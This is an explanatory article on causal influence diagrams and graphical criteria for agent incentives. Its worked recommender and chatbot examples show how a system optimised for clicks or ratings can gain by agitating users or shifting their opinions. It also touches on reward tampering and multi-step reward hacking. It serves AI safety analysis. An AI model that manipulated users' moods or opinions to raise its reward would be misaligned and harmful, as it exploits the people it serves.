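# Graphical incentive criteria and the estimation of hidden human states

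## What is a causal influence diagram, and where does a person's hidden state fit in it?

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's decisions, the quantities the agent maximises (its utilities) and other relevant variables. Its arrows represent causal influence and never form a loop. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. AI safety researchers use the causal version to predict how a machine learning system will behave after it is trained to maximise a given objective.

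Some variables in a causal influence diagram may be states of a person's mind, such as a belief, a preference, or a mood. These states are hidden because an analyst cannot measure them directly and has to infer them from evidence such as survey answers or clicks. A hidden state can still have a node in the diagram.

### The recommender, node by node

The standard example comes from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021). A system recommends a series of posts to a user, and its designers score it on clicks. They want it to recommend posts that suit the user's interests, without using polarising posts to change the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict.

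The posts are the decision node, drawn as a square. Clicks are the utility node, which has no outgoing arrows. The other three nodes are structure nodes: the user's original opinion, the system's model of that opinion, and the influenced opinion, which is what the user thinks after seeing the posts. The user's opinion needs two nodes because the diagram allows no loops, and a single node would have to both influence the choice of posts and be influenced by them.

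The arrows then go in as follows. The original opinion feeds the system's model of it, and the model feeds the decision. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent has that value available when it chooses. The posts affect the influenced opinion, and so does the original opinion. Clicks depend on the posts and on the influenced opinion. A directed path is any route that follows the arrows forward, and two such routes lead from the decision to the utility:

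posts → clicks

posts → influenced opinion → clicks

No directed path leads from the posts to the user's original opinion. The absence of a path is a causal claim, just as an arrow is. Here it means that the system's recommendations cannot change what the user thought before seeing them.

The arrows have to be causal in a strong sense, and correlations are not enough to determine them. Everitt and colleagues give an example of two diagrams that match on the probability of every outcome under every decision rule, although only one has an arrow from an intermediate variable to the utility. If that variable does affect the utility, only the diagram with the arrow gives the right answer about incentives.

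### From a drawing to a model

The diagram itself contains no numbers. To add them, the modeller gives every node except the decision a structural function, which is a rule that sets the variable's value based on its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and one exogenous variable, which represents everything the diagram leaves out. All the randomness in the model comes from the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another and have known probabilities. The diagram, the functions and the probabilities together make a structural causal influence model.

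The decision node has no function until the agent supplies one, called a policy, which maps what the agent sees to what it does and may include some randomness. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utility nodes. Once a policy is in place, the model becomes an ordinary structural causal model, the kind Judea Pearl made standard in the study of causation.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple content recommender. A user prefers comedy or drama, each with probability one half. The algorithm knows the user's preference and can show comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches only if the content matches their preference or is addictive. The algorithm's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Showing each user what they prefer and showing everyone addictive content both earn the maximum utility, so nothing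 in the model favours the benign policy.

The hidden state occupies a different position in each of the two recommender examples. In Ward's example, the user's preference is upstream of the decision: it affects what the system shows but is not affected by it. In the example of Everitt and colleagues, the opinion is downstream, because what the system shows influences it. Worries about manipulation concern downstream states, and stating them precisely requires a way to describe the part of an effect that passes through the opinion.

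### Clicks from an opinion that another post would have left

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, cutting the arrows into that variable and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For example, $O_d$ denotes the opinion the user would have if the system had to show post *d*.

Suppose the system shows a political post. We can ask how often the user would click on it if their opinion were the one an apolitical post would have left them with. No real user is ever in this position, since each has the opinion left by the post they actually saw. But the model determines the answer, because its functions specify what opinion the apolitical post would produce and how a person with that opinion would react to the political one. This quantity is called a nested counterfactual and written $U_{O_d}$. It is the utility when the opinion is what it would have been if the system had shown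 post *d*, while the post shown is still the one the policy chose.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) also explains nested counterfactuals, using the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online. Putting it online affects test results both directly and through attendance. The nested counterfactual is the test result if the lecture were not online but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online.

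Some invented figures show how this works for the recommender. Suppose a political post leaves every user agitated, an apolitical post leaves every user calm, and the chance of a click is as follows:

| Post shown | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Apolitical | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The political post yields 0.6, partly because it agitates the user who sees it, and the apolitical post yields 0.4, so the optimal policy is to show the political post. The nested counterfactual still shows the political post but gives the user the calm opinion, which lowers the yield to 0.3.

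The political post's total advantage of 0.2 therefore has two parts. If the user's opinion stayed calm, switching from the apolitical to the political post would lose 0.1. The change in opinion then adds 0.3. This second part is the indirect effect, the part of the decision's effect on clicks that runs through the opinion, and it is the only reason the political post has an advantage.

### The definition of an instrumental control incentive

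Carey and colleagues point out that a 2019 definition of an agent's incentive to control a variable was too broad. It said, roughly, that an agent has such an incentive whenever it could gain by setting the variable at will. By that definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. In the recommender, the user's *original* opinion would also count, since a system that could change it might well earn more clicks.

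Their remedy is to consider only such control as the agent can exert through its decision, which is what the nested counterfactual expresses. In the version of Everitt and colleagues, a model with a single decision contains an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X*, in a given decision context, if for all optimal policies $\pi^*$

$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa^D].$$

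Here $pa^D$ is what the agent sees when it decides, and *U* is total utility. The right side is the expected utility of the optimal policy. The left side is the same, except that *X* takes the value it would have had under decision *d*. The formula leaves *d* unspecified, but Carey and colleagues had specified that for every optimal policy there must be some context that can arise, and some alternative decision *d*, for which the two sides differ. In the invented example, the sides are 0.3 and 0.6 and there is only one optimal policy, so the incentive is present.

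The definition requires only that the two sides be unequal. Meeting it shows that the route through *X* affects utility, but not by how much or in which direction. Effects of 0.001 and 0.3 on the click rate both satisfy it.

The condition also has to hold under *every* optimal policy. If the apolitical row of the table were 0.6 in both columns, political and apolitical posts would do equally well, and a system that showed apolitical posts would get 0.6 whatever the user's opinion. Because this optimal policy makes no use of the opinion, there would be no incentive, even though another optimal policy would still leave every user agitated.

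Side effects do not count either. An agent has no instrumental control incentive over a variable if shifting it contributes nothing to utility, even if every optimal policy shifts it in the same way. For example, a recommender might make all its users gloomier even though their gloom has no effect on clicks. The definition excludes this harm by design because it covers only effects that serve the agent as a means.

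The definition of an incentive doesn't require a system to have a plan or a picture of its user's mind. Ward and colleagues note that a structural causal influence model may describe either the world as the agent represents it or the world as it is. On the second, objective reading, a recommender can have an incentive over users' opinions without representing opinions, because the incentive comes from the optimisation that produced the recommender. For this reason, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that the agent is often the trained system together with its training process. A finished policy will not adapt if users begin to react differently, whereas retraining would produce a different policy. Ward and colleagues also distinguish incentive from intention, which in their account concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. An instrumental control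 incentive concerns how control over a variable would affect an optimal policy.

The definition covers one decision at a time. According to Everitt and colleagues, that is enough for supervised learning and for the one-off choice of a policy in a longer interaction. For a chain of separate decisions, the modeller can assume how the later ones will be made and analyse the remaining one.

### Hidden from the agent, or hidden from the analyst

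"Unobserved" has two meanings in this field, and they come apart.

One is that the agent does not see the variable before it decides, so the graph has no information link from the variable to the decision. In Everitt and colleagues' example, no arrow runs from the original opinion to the posts, so the system has only its own model of that opinion, which may be wrong. Ward and colleagues draw an arrow straight from the preference to the recommendation because they assume the algorithm has inferred the preference from past behaviour. The two graphs differ by one node, and they allow a policy to depend on different variables. The system cannot see the influenced opinion in time, however the graph is drawn, because that opinion comes after the decision.

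The other meaning is that the analyst cannot measure the variable. The diagram has no symbol for this, so a node for despair looks the same as a node for room temperature, which is easy to measure.

Researchers may be able to measure a variable that an AI system cannot observe. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. The right intake depends on physical activity, which the system cannot measure, so it receives a step count instead. Researchers could measure the same user's activity fairly well in a laboratory, but the diagram would not change, because the system would still receive only the step count. The reverse also happens, when a platform's ranking system receives signals about its users that outside researchers cannot access.

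Both conditions hold for the influenced opinion, so they are easy to confuse. A footnote in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) splits users' preferences and similar states into an observed and an unobserved part. "Observed" here means observed by the agent, so the split would not help an analyst judge whether a questionnaire could capture either part.

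Kenton and colleagues advise that it should be fully clear how to measure each variable in a causal diagram and how to intervene on it, since otherwise its causal relations to other variables are ill-defined. Taken strictly, this might seem to exclude hidden states, but the same passage gives a user's preferences as a good example of a variable to include. The two remarks are compatible if the modeller only has to specify a procedure, whether or not anyone can carry it out. For instance, a modeller can define a change of opinion on immigration as a change in the answers the user would give to a patient interviewer they trusted, without ever holding the interview. The variable's possible values must also cover every case without overlapping, so "for" and "against" are not enough when many users have no view. If a node is labelled "wellbeing" with no such account behind it, its arrows have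 no definite meaning, and any proof that relies on them is unclear too.

### Identification and estimation

Suppose the analyst wants the indirect effect itself, the 0.3 in the example. Whether data can supply it is a question in two stages.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines this using the set of models that the assumptions allow. A quantity is identifiable from what one observes if all the models in that set that match the observations give the same value for the quantity. To show that a quantity is not identifiable, it is enough to find two allowed models that produce the same data but give different values for the quantity.

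Two models of the recommender can give the same click rates but different indirect effects. One is the invented table. In the other, everyone, calm or agitated, clicks on political posts with probability 0.6 and on apolitical posts with probability 0.4. When posts are assigned at random, both models give these click rates. The experiment identifies the total effect, 0.2, but not the indirect effect, which is 0.3 in the invented table and zero in the other model. It also can't show whether there is an instrumental control incentive, which is present only in the first model. Adding more users wouldn't settle either question without a different kind of data or further assumptions.

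Estimation, the second stage, means calculating a value from finite data, with some margin of error. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term "identifiability" in 1949, insisted on keeping the two problems apart. Knowing that a value is identifiable tells us little about how accurately we can estimate it. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological study, fits decision models to the choices of language models. One of its parameters is identifiable throughout, but the proof of this does not predict how much additional choices will reduce the error in estimating it. Doubling the number of choices of one type reduced the error by 27.1 per cent, while adding the same number of another type instead brought no clear improvement.

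Some conclusions about a user's hidden opinion can be drawn from the diagram alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that if no directed path runs from the decision through a variable to the utility, there is no instrumental control incentive on that variable, whatever the functions and probabilities. If such a path exists, the diagram cannot distinguish an indirect effect of 0.3 from one of zero, so numbers are needed to determine whether the incentive is present. The incentive's definition compares two expected utilities, one of them in a situation that no user is ever in, and clicks alone cannot settle whether they differ.

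## Why can a graph rule out an incentive over a state that nobody can measure?

The proof that a missing path rules out the incentive is short and doesn't require measuring anything. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one structural causal influence model with that graph has the incentive.

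The criterion is sound (the "only if" half), meaning that if the path is missing, no model with that graph has the incentive. It is also complete (the "if" half), because at least one model with that graph has the incentive whenever the path exists.

### Two ways for the path to be missing

The nested counterfactual sets only *X* to the value it would have had under some decision *d*. If no directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility, then either no directed path leads from the decision to *X* or none leads from *X* to a utility. Otherwise, the two paths together would form a directed path from the decision through *X* to a utility.

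The user's original opinion is an example of the first case. Once all the exogenous variables are fixed, the values of a node's parents determine its value. Changing the posts can therefore affect only nodes that can be reached from the posts by following the arrows, and the original opinion is not one of them. The opinion the user "would have had under *d*" is the same as their actual original opinion. Setting *X* to that value changes nothing, so the nested counterfactual equals the actual utility.

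In the second case, the recommender's graph has an added node for the user's gloom, with an arrow from the posts to gloom and no arrow out of it. The posts may change gloom (*X*) a great deal. But by the same reasoning about arrows, a change in gloom can affect only nodes downstream of it, and clicks are not downstream. The nested counterfactual therefore again equals the actual utility.

In both cases the equality holds for every setting of the exogenous variables, so the averages are also equal, whatever the agent sees when it decides. The incentive is therefore absent, because its definition requires the averages to differ.

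The argument holds however the posts affect gloom, whether they deepen it, relieve it, or affect only users who were already lonely. It applies to each setting of the exogenous variables separately, so it doesn't matter how probable each setting is. Nobody has to define a scale for gloom or find a survey question that measures it.

When the path is missing, every model with the graph has an indirect effect of exactly zero, so the effect can be identified from the graph without any data.

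The proof covers more cases than the theorem states. It holds for any policy, so even a badly trained recommender gains no clicks through its effect on users' gloom. It also holds when the exogenous variables are dependent. Suppose loneliness, which the diagram omits, makes some users both gloomier and more likely to click. Gloom would then correlate with clicks in the data, but it still would not lie on a path from posts to clicks, so the conclusion would still hold.

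The proof assumes that where the diagram has no arrow, there is no direct effect. If gloom itself keeps people scrolling and clicking, the diagram is wrong and the conclusion no longer follows. The theorem can't be used to check the diagram, and for a hidden state the evidence may be hard to get.

### A path is only a possibility

To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues construct a model for any graph that contains the path. The decision can be 0 or 1, every later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path stays at 0. The only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If *X* took the value it would have had under decision 0, the variables after it would copy that 0, and the utility would be 0. The two sides of the definition are then 0 and 1, so the incentive is present.

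In the recommender example, a political post in this model agitates every user, and users click if and only if they are agitated. The graph still has a direct arrow from posts to clicks, but clicks don't depend directly on posts in this model. This is absurd as psychology, but the theorem needs only one model, plausible or not. Because such a model always exists, no test that uses only the arrows could rule out an incentive on the influenced opinion.

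An arrow from a parent *X* to *Y* allows *Y* to depend on *X*, but the function for *Y* need not use *X*. This also explains why the criterion gives firm answers in only one direction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), a study of agents that interfere with the process that computes their reward, concludes that a diagram can establish that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that one is present.

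The theorem in *Agent Incentives* supports only the claim that a graph admits an instrumental control incentive. This is easy to forget when applying the theorem. Everitt and colleagues themselves apply the criterion to the recommender and then write that the influenced opinion "has" such an incentive.

Carey (2024) notes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that nobody has established how often an incentive that a graph admits is real. He suggests that a proof might follow the pattern of a 1995 result by Christopher Meek, which showed that variables a graph leaves connected are statistically dependent in almost all models. Such a theorem would probably be less useful than it sounds, because "almost all" would include models in which the opinion changes the click rate by one part in a billion. Models with the same graph can also differ in the direction of the effect.

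### Controlling, responding and having an impact

Three other concepts have graphical criteria of the same type, and a hidden state may pass one test and fail another.

A variable has positive value of control if the agent could do better by choosing that variable's function $g^X$ as well as its own policy:

$$\max_{\pi} E_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} E_{\pi}[U_{g^X}].$$

Carey gives the example of a player who wins 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. A player who can't see the coin wins 0.5 on average. A player who could also set the coin could always win by making it land heads, so control of the coin is worth 0.5. But the player has no instrumental control incentive on the coin, because the guess doesn't affect how it lands. Carey and colleagues found the 2019 notion of an incentive, positive value of control, too broad.

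The graph admits positive value of control for *X* if and only if the "minimal reduction" contains a directed path from *X* to a utility. The minimal reduction is the graph that remains after the analyst deletes every information link that cannot help the agent. A link cannot help if the observation adds no information about the utilities the agent can affect, given its decision and everything else it sees. Analysts check this with d-separation, a test that also uses only the arrows.

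The calorie recommender of Everitt and colleagues shows why the deletion matters. Suppose the system sees both the user's step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated from it. The estimate adds no information to the step count, so its link to the system's decision is deleted. That link was the only path from the estimate to the user's fitness, so controlling the estimate has no value. An older test required only that a variable be upstream of a utility, so it would not have ruled out an incentive to control the estimate.

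A response incentive concerns the world's influence on the decision. It is present on *X* if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on *X* would change the decision in at least one setting of the exogenous variables. The graph admits a response incentive on *X* if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from *X* to the decision. So *X* must influence what the agent observes, and the agent must have a reason to use that observation.

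The fourth concept, the impact incentive, comes from Carey's thesis and covers the side effects that instrumental control incentives leave out. The analyst picks a baseline policy, a measure of distance and a threshold above zero. There is an impact incentive on *X* if every optimal policy moves *X* further than the threshold from the value it would have had under the baseline. The printed definition covers only variables the decision cannot affect, on which no policy could have any impact. This is presumably a slip, because Carey's theorem and example both concern variables the decision can affect.

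The criterion for impact incentives requires that *X* and at least one utility be downstream of the decision, though *X* and the utility need not be connected to each other. If *X* is not downstream, it has the same value under every policy. If no utility is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has no impact relative to itself. When both are downstream, a model in which *X* and the utility each copy the decision has the incentive.

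Here are the four criteria applied to the recommender, with gloom included. "No" means that the incentive, or positive value of control, is proven absent, and "possible" means that the graph allows it.

| Node | Value of control | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinion | Possible | Possible | No | No |
| System's model of that opinion | Possible | Possible | No | No |
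| Influenced opinion | Possible | No | Possible | Possible |
| Gloom | No | No | No | Possible |
| Clicks | Possible | No | Possible | Possible |

The theorems on response and impact incentives are about structure nodes, but the same reasoning gives the entries for clicks.

The designers want the system to have a response incentive on the user's original opinion, because they want posts that suit the user's interests. The system can respond to that opinion through its model of the user, so an agent's decisions can depend on a state that is hidden from it.

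It is harder to reassure users about gloom, because the recommender could still make them gloomy despite the proof that it gains nothing from doing so. Carey makes a similar point about persuasive videos. These may be videos that users would have clicked on before their preferences changed, in which case a system that optimizes for clicks will show them and shift preferences without gaining from the shift.

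In practice the impact criterion rules out very little. An agent whose decision affected no utility would have nothing to optimise, so the utility half of the condition almost always holds. The criterion therefore depends mostly on whether the system's output can affect the hidden state. Few analysts would leave out an arrow from the output to the mood of a person who reads it every day.

### What the system sees

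Removing an information link can reverse some of these conclusions. Everitt and colleagues use the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race affects which school students attend, and the school affects their education and therefore their grades. Gender affects none of these.

An applicant's race is not an input to the predictor, but the graph admits a response incentive on race because race can influence the prediction through the applicant's school. The graph admits no response incentive on gender, which is an input, because gender carries no information about grades. If the university removes the school from the inputs, the graph rules out a response incentive on race.

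A response incentive on race is present exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that it would treat an applicant differently if their race were different. The theorem shows only that at least one optimal predictor would not use gender, so an imperfectly trained predictor still might.

Making the same change to the recommender means deleting the link from the system's model of the user to the posts. This removes the response incentives on the original opinion and on the model. It also removes the value of controlling the model, which affected clicks only through the posts. Controlling the original opinion may still have value because that opinion still affects the influenced opinion.

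The instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinion remains possible, and deleting information links cannot remove it from the graph. The criterion requires a path that starts at the decision. An information link points into the decision, so it could lie on such a path only if the path looped back, which the graph does not allow. A recommender that has no information about individual users can no longer tailor its posts, but it can still show everyone the post that agitates people into clicking, as the optimal policy did in the invented figures.

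Withholding one observation can also make another useful. If the calorie recommender no longer received the step count but still received the walking-distance estimate, the estimate would be its only information about the user's physical activity. The graph would then admit a response incentive on the estimate, which had been useless before.

The verdicts that depend on deleting useless links are also a little more fragile than the one on instrumental control, because d-separation assumes that the exogenous variables are independent. If some factor outside the diagram linked gender to grades, gender would carry information, and the "no" for gender would be unjustified.

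### Strength, training and the boundary of the agent

Everitt and colleagues call the reliance on causal structure alone "both a strength and a weakness". An analyst can draw formal conclusions without knowing the quantitative relationships, but must know the causal ones, and the results don't help in comparing the strength of two incentives. Everitt and colleagues add that the causal relationships often follow from the designers' own choices of agent and objective, and that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams.

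Carey says the criteria are most useful when experts know what causes what but not by how much. With abundant experimental data, he points out, one might compute the safety property directly, without a graph. Researchers studying a hidden state can rarely do that, so a structural proof is especially attractive to them, although the causal structure is no easier to know.

An agent can have a real incentive and still not act on it. A weak recommender, for example, might never learn that agitated users click more. Carey and colleagues claim only that incentive analysis predicts behaviour "(imperfectly)", assuming the agent is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals. In the reward tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues expect instrumental goals to matter mainly for systems capable enough to exploit them, though they leave open whether this takes sophisticated causal reasoning.

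The verdict can also depend on what the analyst counts as the agent, which is a more awkward problem. Carey illustrates this with Q-learning, a training method in which a system learns how much reward to expect from each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Suppose an action affects the next state of the environment, and that state determines the reward.

If the whole learner is the agent and reward is its utility, the next state lies on the path from decision to utility, and the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on it. The analyst could instead treat only the component that picks the highest-scoring action as the agent. Its utility is then the score, which depends on the current state and the action. The next state is now off the path, so the graph no longer admits the incentive, although the program is unchanged. Carey warns that any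 harmful influence on the next state could still be finely tuned to the objective.

The same move would work on a recommender. Someone could name the software's *predicted* click score as the utility, omit any arrow from users' later opinions to that score, and conclude that the software has no incentive to change opinions. That conclusion is worth little if the company keeps retraining the predictor on real clicks, including those of people whose opinions the posts have changed. Kenton and colleagues argue that the agent is often the trained system together with its training process, which favours a graph that includes the retraining.

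### Reducing a conversation to one decision

All four criteria apply to a single decision, but a chatbot makes a new one at every turn. Everitt and colleagues mention two ways around this, one of which is to treat the choice of the chatbot's whole policy as the decision. The decision node then represents the policy, and each reply becomes an ordinary node that depends on the policy and the conversation so far.

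The other way is to analyse one reply at a time and assume a rule for each of the others, which turns those into ordinary nodes as well. Whether an incentive is *present* may then depend on the assumed rules. In Carey's example, an agent chooses the two digits of a combination lock one after the other, and the lock opens only on 9 and 9. If the assumed first digit is 9, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit stored in the lock. It has no such incentive if the first digit is 8, because the lock will stay shut whatever the second digit is.

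A finding that an incentive is absent does not have this weakness. Carey proves that if a decision fails the graphical criterion when all the other decisions are turned into ordinary nodes, no rules for those other decisions, optimal or not, can create the incentive at that decision. This holds for response, instrumental control and impact incentives.

Consider a support chatbot that replies twice and then receives a rating from the user. The first reply affects the user's mood, the mood affects what the user writes next, and the chatbot reads that message before replying again. Assume that the rating depends only on the second reply, so that mood has no direct effect on it. There is still a directed path:

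first reply → mood → user's message → second reply → rating

The graph therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on mood, even though the chatbot is not rewarded for mood itself. This incentive can be benign. In the reward tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues observe that when every path from a variable to a utility passes through the agent's own later actions, the only instrumental reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. For instance, a chatbot might calm a distressed user so that the next message describes the problem more clearly.

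Proving from a graph that an incentive is absent is therefore harder for long conversations than for single recommendations. A mood that arises early in a conversation is off the path only if it affects neither the rating nor anything the user writes that the chatbot later reads.

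## What can differ between systems that share the same graph?

A recommender's graph might have three arrows, from its posts to a user's agitation, from agitation to clicks, and from posts directly to clicks. Because agitation lies on a path from posts to clicks, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on agitation. Whether a particular recommender has that incentive, and what it gains from influencing agitation, depends on the numerical values of these effects.

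Suppose political posts leave 60 per cent of users agitated and apolitical posts leave 20 per cent. The click rate is

$$0.40 + bA + cP,$$

where *A* is 1 for an agitated user and 0 for a calm one, and *P* is 1 for a political post and 0 for an apolitical one. The number *c* is the direct appeal of political posts, fixed here at 0.02. The number *b* is the change in a user's chance of clicking when they become agitated. Each value of *b* gives a different recommender with the same three arrows.

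### Four recommenders

| *b* | Political post | Apolitical post | Optimal post | Optimal post, with the agitation the other post would have caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.46 | Political | 0.48 |
| −0.3 | 0.24 | 0.34 | Apolitical | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.40 | Political | 0.42 |
| −0.03 | 0.402 | 0.394 | Political | 0.414 |

All the figures are click rates. The last column gives the nested counterfactual from the definition. The incentive is present when that value differs from the click rate of the optimal post.

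With *b* = 0.3, a political post earns 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.02 = 0.60. If the same post left only 20 per cent of users agitated, it would earn 0.48. The incentive is therefore present, and the system gains 0.12 clicks per post through agitation. Everitt and colleagues' *Agent Incentives* identifies this quantity with Pearl's natural indirect effect.

With *b* = −0.3, agitated users click less, so the system prefers apolitical posts. The incentive is still present and its value is still 0.12, but the system now gets that value by keeping users calm, so someone worried about users' moods would have little reason to object.

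With *b* = 0, the two click rates in the definition are both 0.42, so there is no incentive over agitation. The system still shows political posts for the extra 0.02 and leaves 60 per cent of its users agitated, the same share as at *b* = 0.3. Here the agitation is a side effect. Of these three recommenders, the one that agitates the fewest people has an incentive over agitation, and it agitates a third as many as the one without the incentive.

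*MONA* (2025), a paper on a training method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, also slips from "admits" to "has". According to one of its theorems, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive over all later states, and an agent trained with the new method does not. The claim about the new method follows from the graph, but the graph only admits an incentive for the ordinary agent, which may have none, like the recommender with *b* = 0.

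### An influence that costs the agent clicks

For the recommender with *b* = −0.03, agitation slightly reduces clicks. The system still shows political posts because their direct appeal adds 0.02 and the agitation they cause subtracts only 0.012. If it could show the same posts without agitating anyone further, it would score 0.414 instead of 0.402. The two sides of the definition differ, so the model contains an instrumental control incentive on agitation, even though the agitation the system causes lowers its score.

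This happens because the definition depends only on whether utility differs. Everitt and colleagues explain the idea by asking whether the choice would matter if the agent could choose how to influence *X* independently of its decision's other effects. Here it would matter, and the system would choose calmer users. It cannot make that choice separately, so it accepts the loss. The same happens for every *b* between −0.05 and 0. Below −0.05, the loss through agitation exceeds 0.02 and the system switches to apolitical posts.

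The reward tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues uses a narrower definition, under which an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event *increases* the agent's observed reward. Agitation meets this condition at *b* = 0.3 and fails it at both negative values. Calm meets it at both negative values, including *b* = −0.03, where the optimal policy nevertheless agitates people. So even this definition is not enough to predict which way the optimal policy will push the user.

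One could also ask whether the hidden state changes what the agent does. Everitt and colleagues mention a notion of intention, proposed by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues in 2015, that includes only the variables that determine how the optimal policy behaves, though they consider it not properly formalised. Such a test would presumably exclude agitation at *b* = 0.3, because the system would show political posts for their direct appeal alone, but include it at *b* = −0.3, where the effect on users reverses the choice of post.

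An analyst who says that a recommender has an incentive over agitation may thus be describing any of several situations. Distinguishing them requires the values of *b*, *c* and the two agitation rates.

### Users who react in opposite ways

The value of *b* can differ between users. Suppose half the users have *b* = 0.3, the other half have *b* = −0.3, and the recommender cannot tell them apart. Political posts have a click rate of 0.60 in the first half and 0.24 in the second, an average of 0.42. Apolitical posts have click rates of 0.46 and 0.34, an average of 0.40. These averages match the click rates of the recommender with *b* = 0, so the system again shows everyone political posts.

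If those posts left users only as agitated as apolitical posts do, the two halves would click at rates of 0.48 and 0.36. The average is again 0.42, so the indirect effect is zero and there is no incentive over agitation, even though agitation changes each user's chance of clicking by 0.3.

The arrow from agitation to clicks has to stay in the graph even though the average effect is zero. *Causal Diagrams* (Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto, 2020), a guide for epidemiologists, explains that an arrow represents the presence of an effect on individuals in the population. The graph therefore still admits the incentive.

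Once the recommender learns which kind of user it is serving, it shows political posts to the users with *b* = 0.3 and apolitical posts to the rest, and its average click rate rises from 0.42 to 0.47. Because the definition applies to each decision context separately, the system now has two opposite incentives where it had none before. It gains 0.12 by agitating the first kind of user and 0.12 by keeping the second kind calm.

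Personalising the posts has also reduced the harm, by a simple count. The share of users who end up agitated has fallen from 60 per cent to 40 per cent, because half of all users now receive the calmer posts. A designer who withheld the information to remove the incentives would leave more people agitated, though the users whom the system now agitates for profit might reasonably object to being singled out.

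The cancellation depends on an exact balance. If 51 per cent of users have *b* = 0.3 and 49 per cent have *b* = −0.3, the average *b* is 0.006, and the system gains 0.0024 clicks per post through agitation. The incentive is formally present but small. An average close to zero may mean that users hardly react to agitation, or that they react strongly in opposite ways. Better information about users would greatly change the system's potential gain only in the second case.

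### Putting signs on the arrows

An analyst who does not know *b* may still know whether agitation makes people more or less likely to click. Michael Wellman formalized this sort of knowledge in *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990). A qualitative probabilistic network is a graph whose arrows carry a plus, a minus or a question mark in place of exact probabilities. *Signed directed acyclic graphs for causal inference* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2010) gives formal rules for signed arrows in causal graphs.

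The precise meaning of a plus is demanding. An arrow from *X* to *Y* is positive if, whenever $x_1 \geq x_0$,

$$P(Y > y \mid x_1, z) \geq P(Y > y \mid x_0, z)$$

for every threshold *y* and every combination *z* of values of *Y*'s other parents. Raising *X* must never make *Y* less likely to exceed any threshold, whatever else is going on. A negative arrow reverses the inequality between the two probabilities. An arrow that satisfies neither condition has no sign.

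The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its arrows. For example, if a post makes users less lonely and lonely people click less, both arrows are negative, so the path through loneliness is positive. If one arrow has no sign, neither does the path, unless another arrow on the path has no effect.

The effects of parallel paths add up. Two paths with the same sign produce a combined effect with that sign, and a path with no effect leaves the sign of the other unchanged. When one path is positive and the other negative, the combined sign is marked with a question mark, because it's impossible to tell which path is stronger without numbers.

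In the recommender, political posts raise agitation and have some direct appeal, so two of the three arrows are positive. The remaining arrow decides the outcome:

| Agitation → clicks | Path through agitation | Total effect of political posts on clicks |
|---|---|---|
| + | + | + |
| 0 | 0 | + |
| − | − | ? |

The question mark applies to two recommenders from the earlier table. At *b* = −0.3 political posts get 0.10 fewer clicks than apolitical ones, and at *b* = −0.03 they get 0.008 more. The two recommenders therefore have opposite optimal posts, even though their signed graphs are identical. We could tell them apart without the exact value of *b* if we knew whether the path through agitation is stronger or weaker than the direct one. *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks* (Carter, 2022) lists several later attempts to add information about strength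 to the signs.

A plus sign also permits no effect, since the inequality allows the two sides to be equal. Signs, like missing arrows, can therefore rule out an effect but cannot establish one. If the path through agitation is positive, the system cannot gain clicks by calming people, but it may or may not gain them by agitating people. Signs still tell an analyst of hidden states more than the bare graph, which can only rule out both directions or neither.

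In an earlier paper, *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Wellman conceded that conclusions from signs are much weaker than those from complete probabilities. He thought they were still useful for discarding obviously inferior plans and identifying important trade-offs. One such trade-off arises when a post's direct appeal attracts clicks but the agitation it causes reduces them.

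### What a question mark leaves open

*Decision Making in Qualitative Influence Diagrams* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 1998) applies the signs to decisions. Its algorithm sends a plus backwards from the utility to each decision node, combining it with the signs along the way. The action is worth taking if a plus arrives, but not if a minus does. A zero means both options are equally good, and a question mark means the signs don't determine which is better.

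Sometimes one more observation settles the decision. In one example, a doctor is deciding whether to remove a child's tonsils. If the child has tonsillitis, operating has a utility of 0.5 and not operating has a utility of 0.2. Without tonsillitis, the utilities are 0.5 and 1.0. The operation's effect on utility therefore has no fixed sign, but the doctor knows that operating is more worthwhile when the child is ill. Once the doctor observes tonsillitis, the algorithm recommends the operation.

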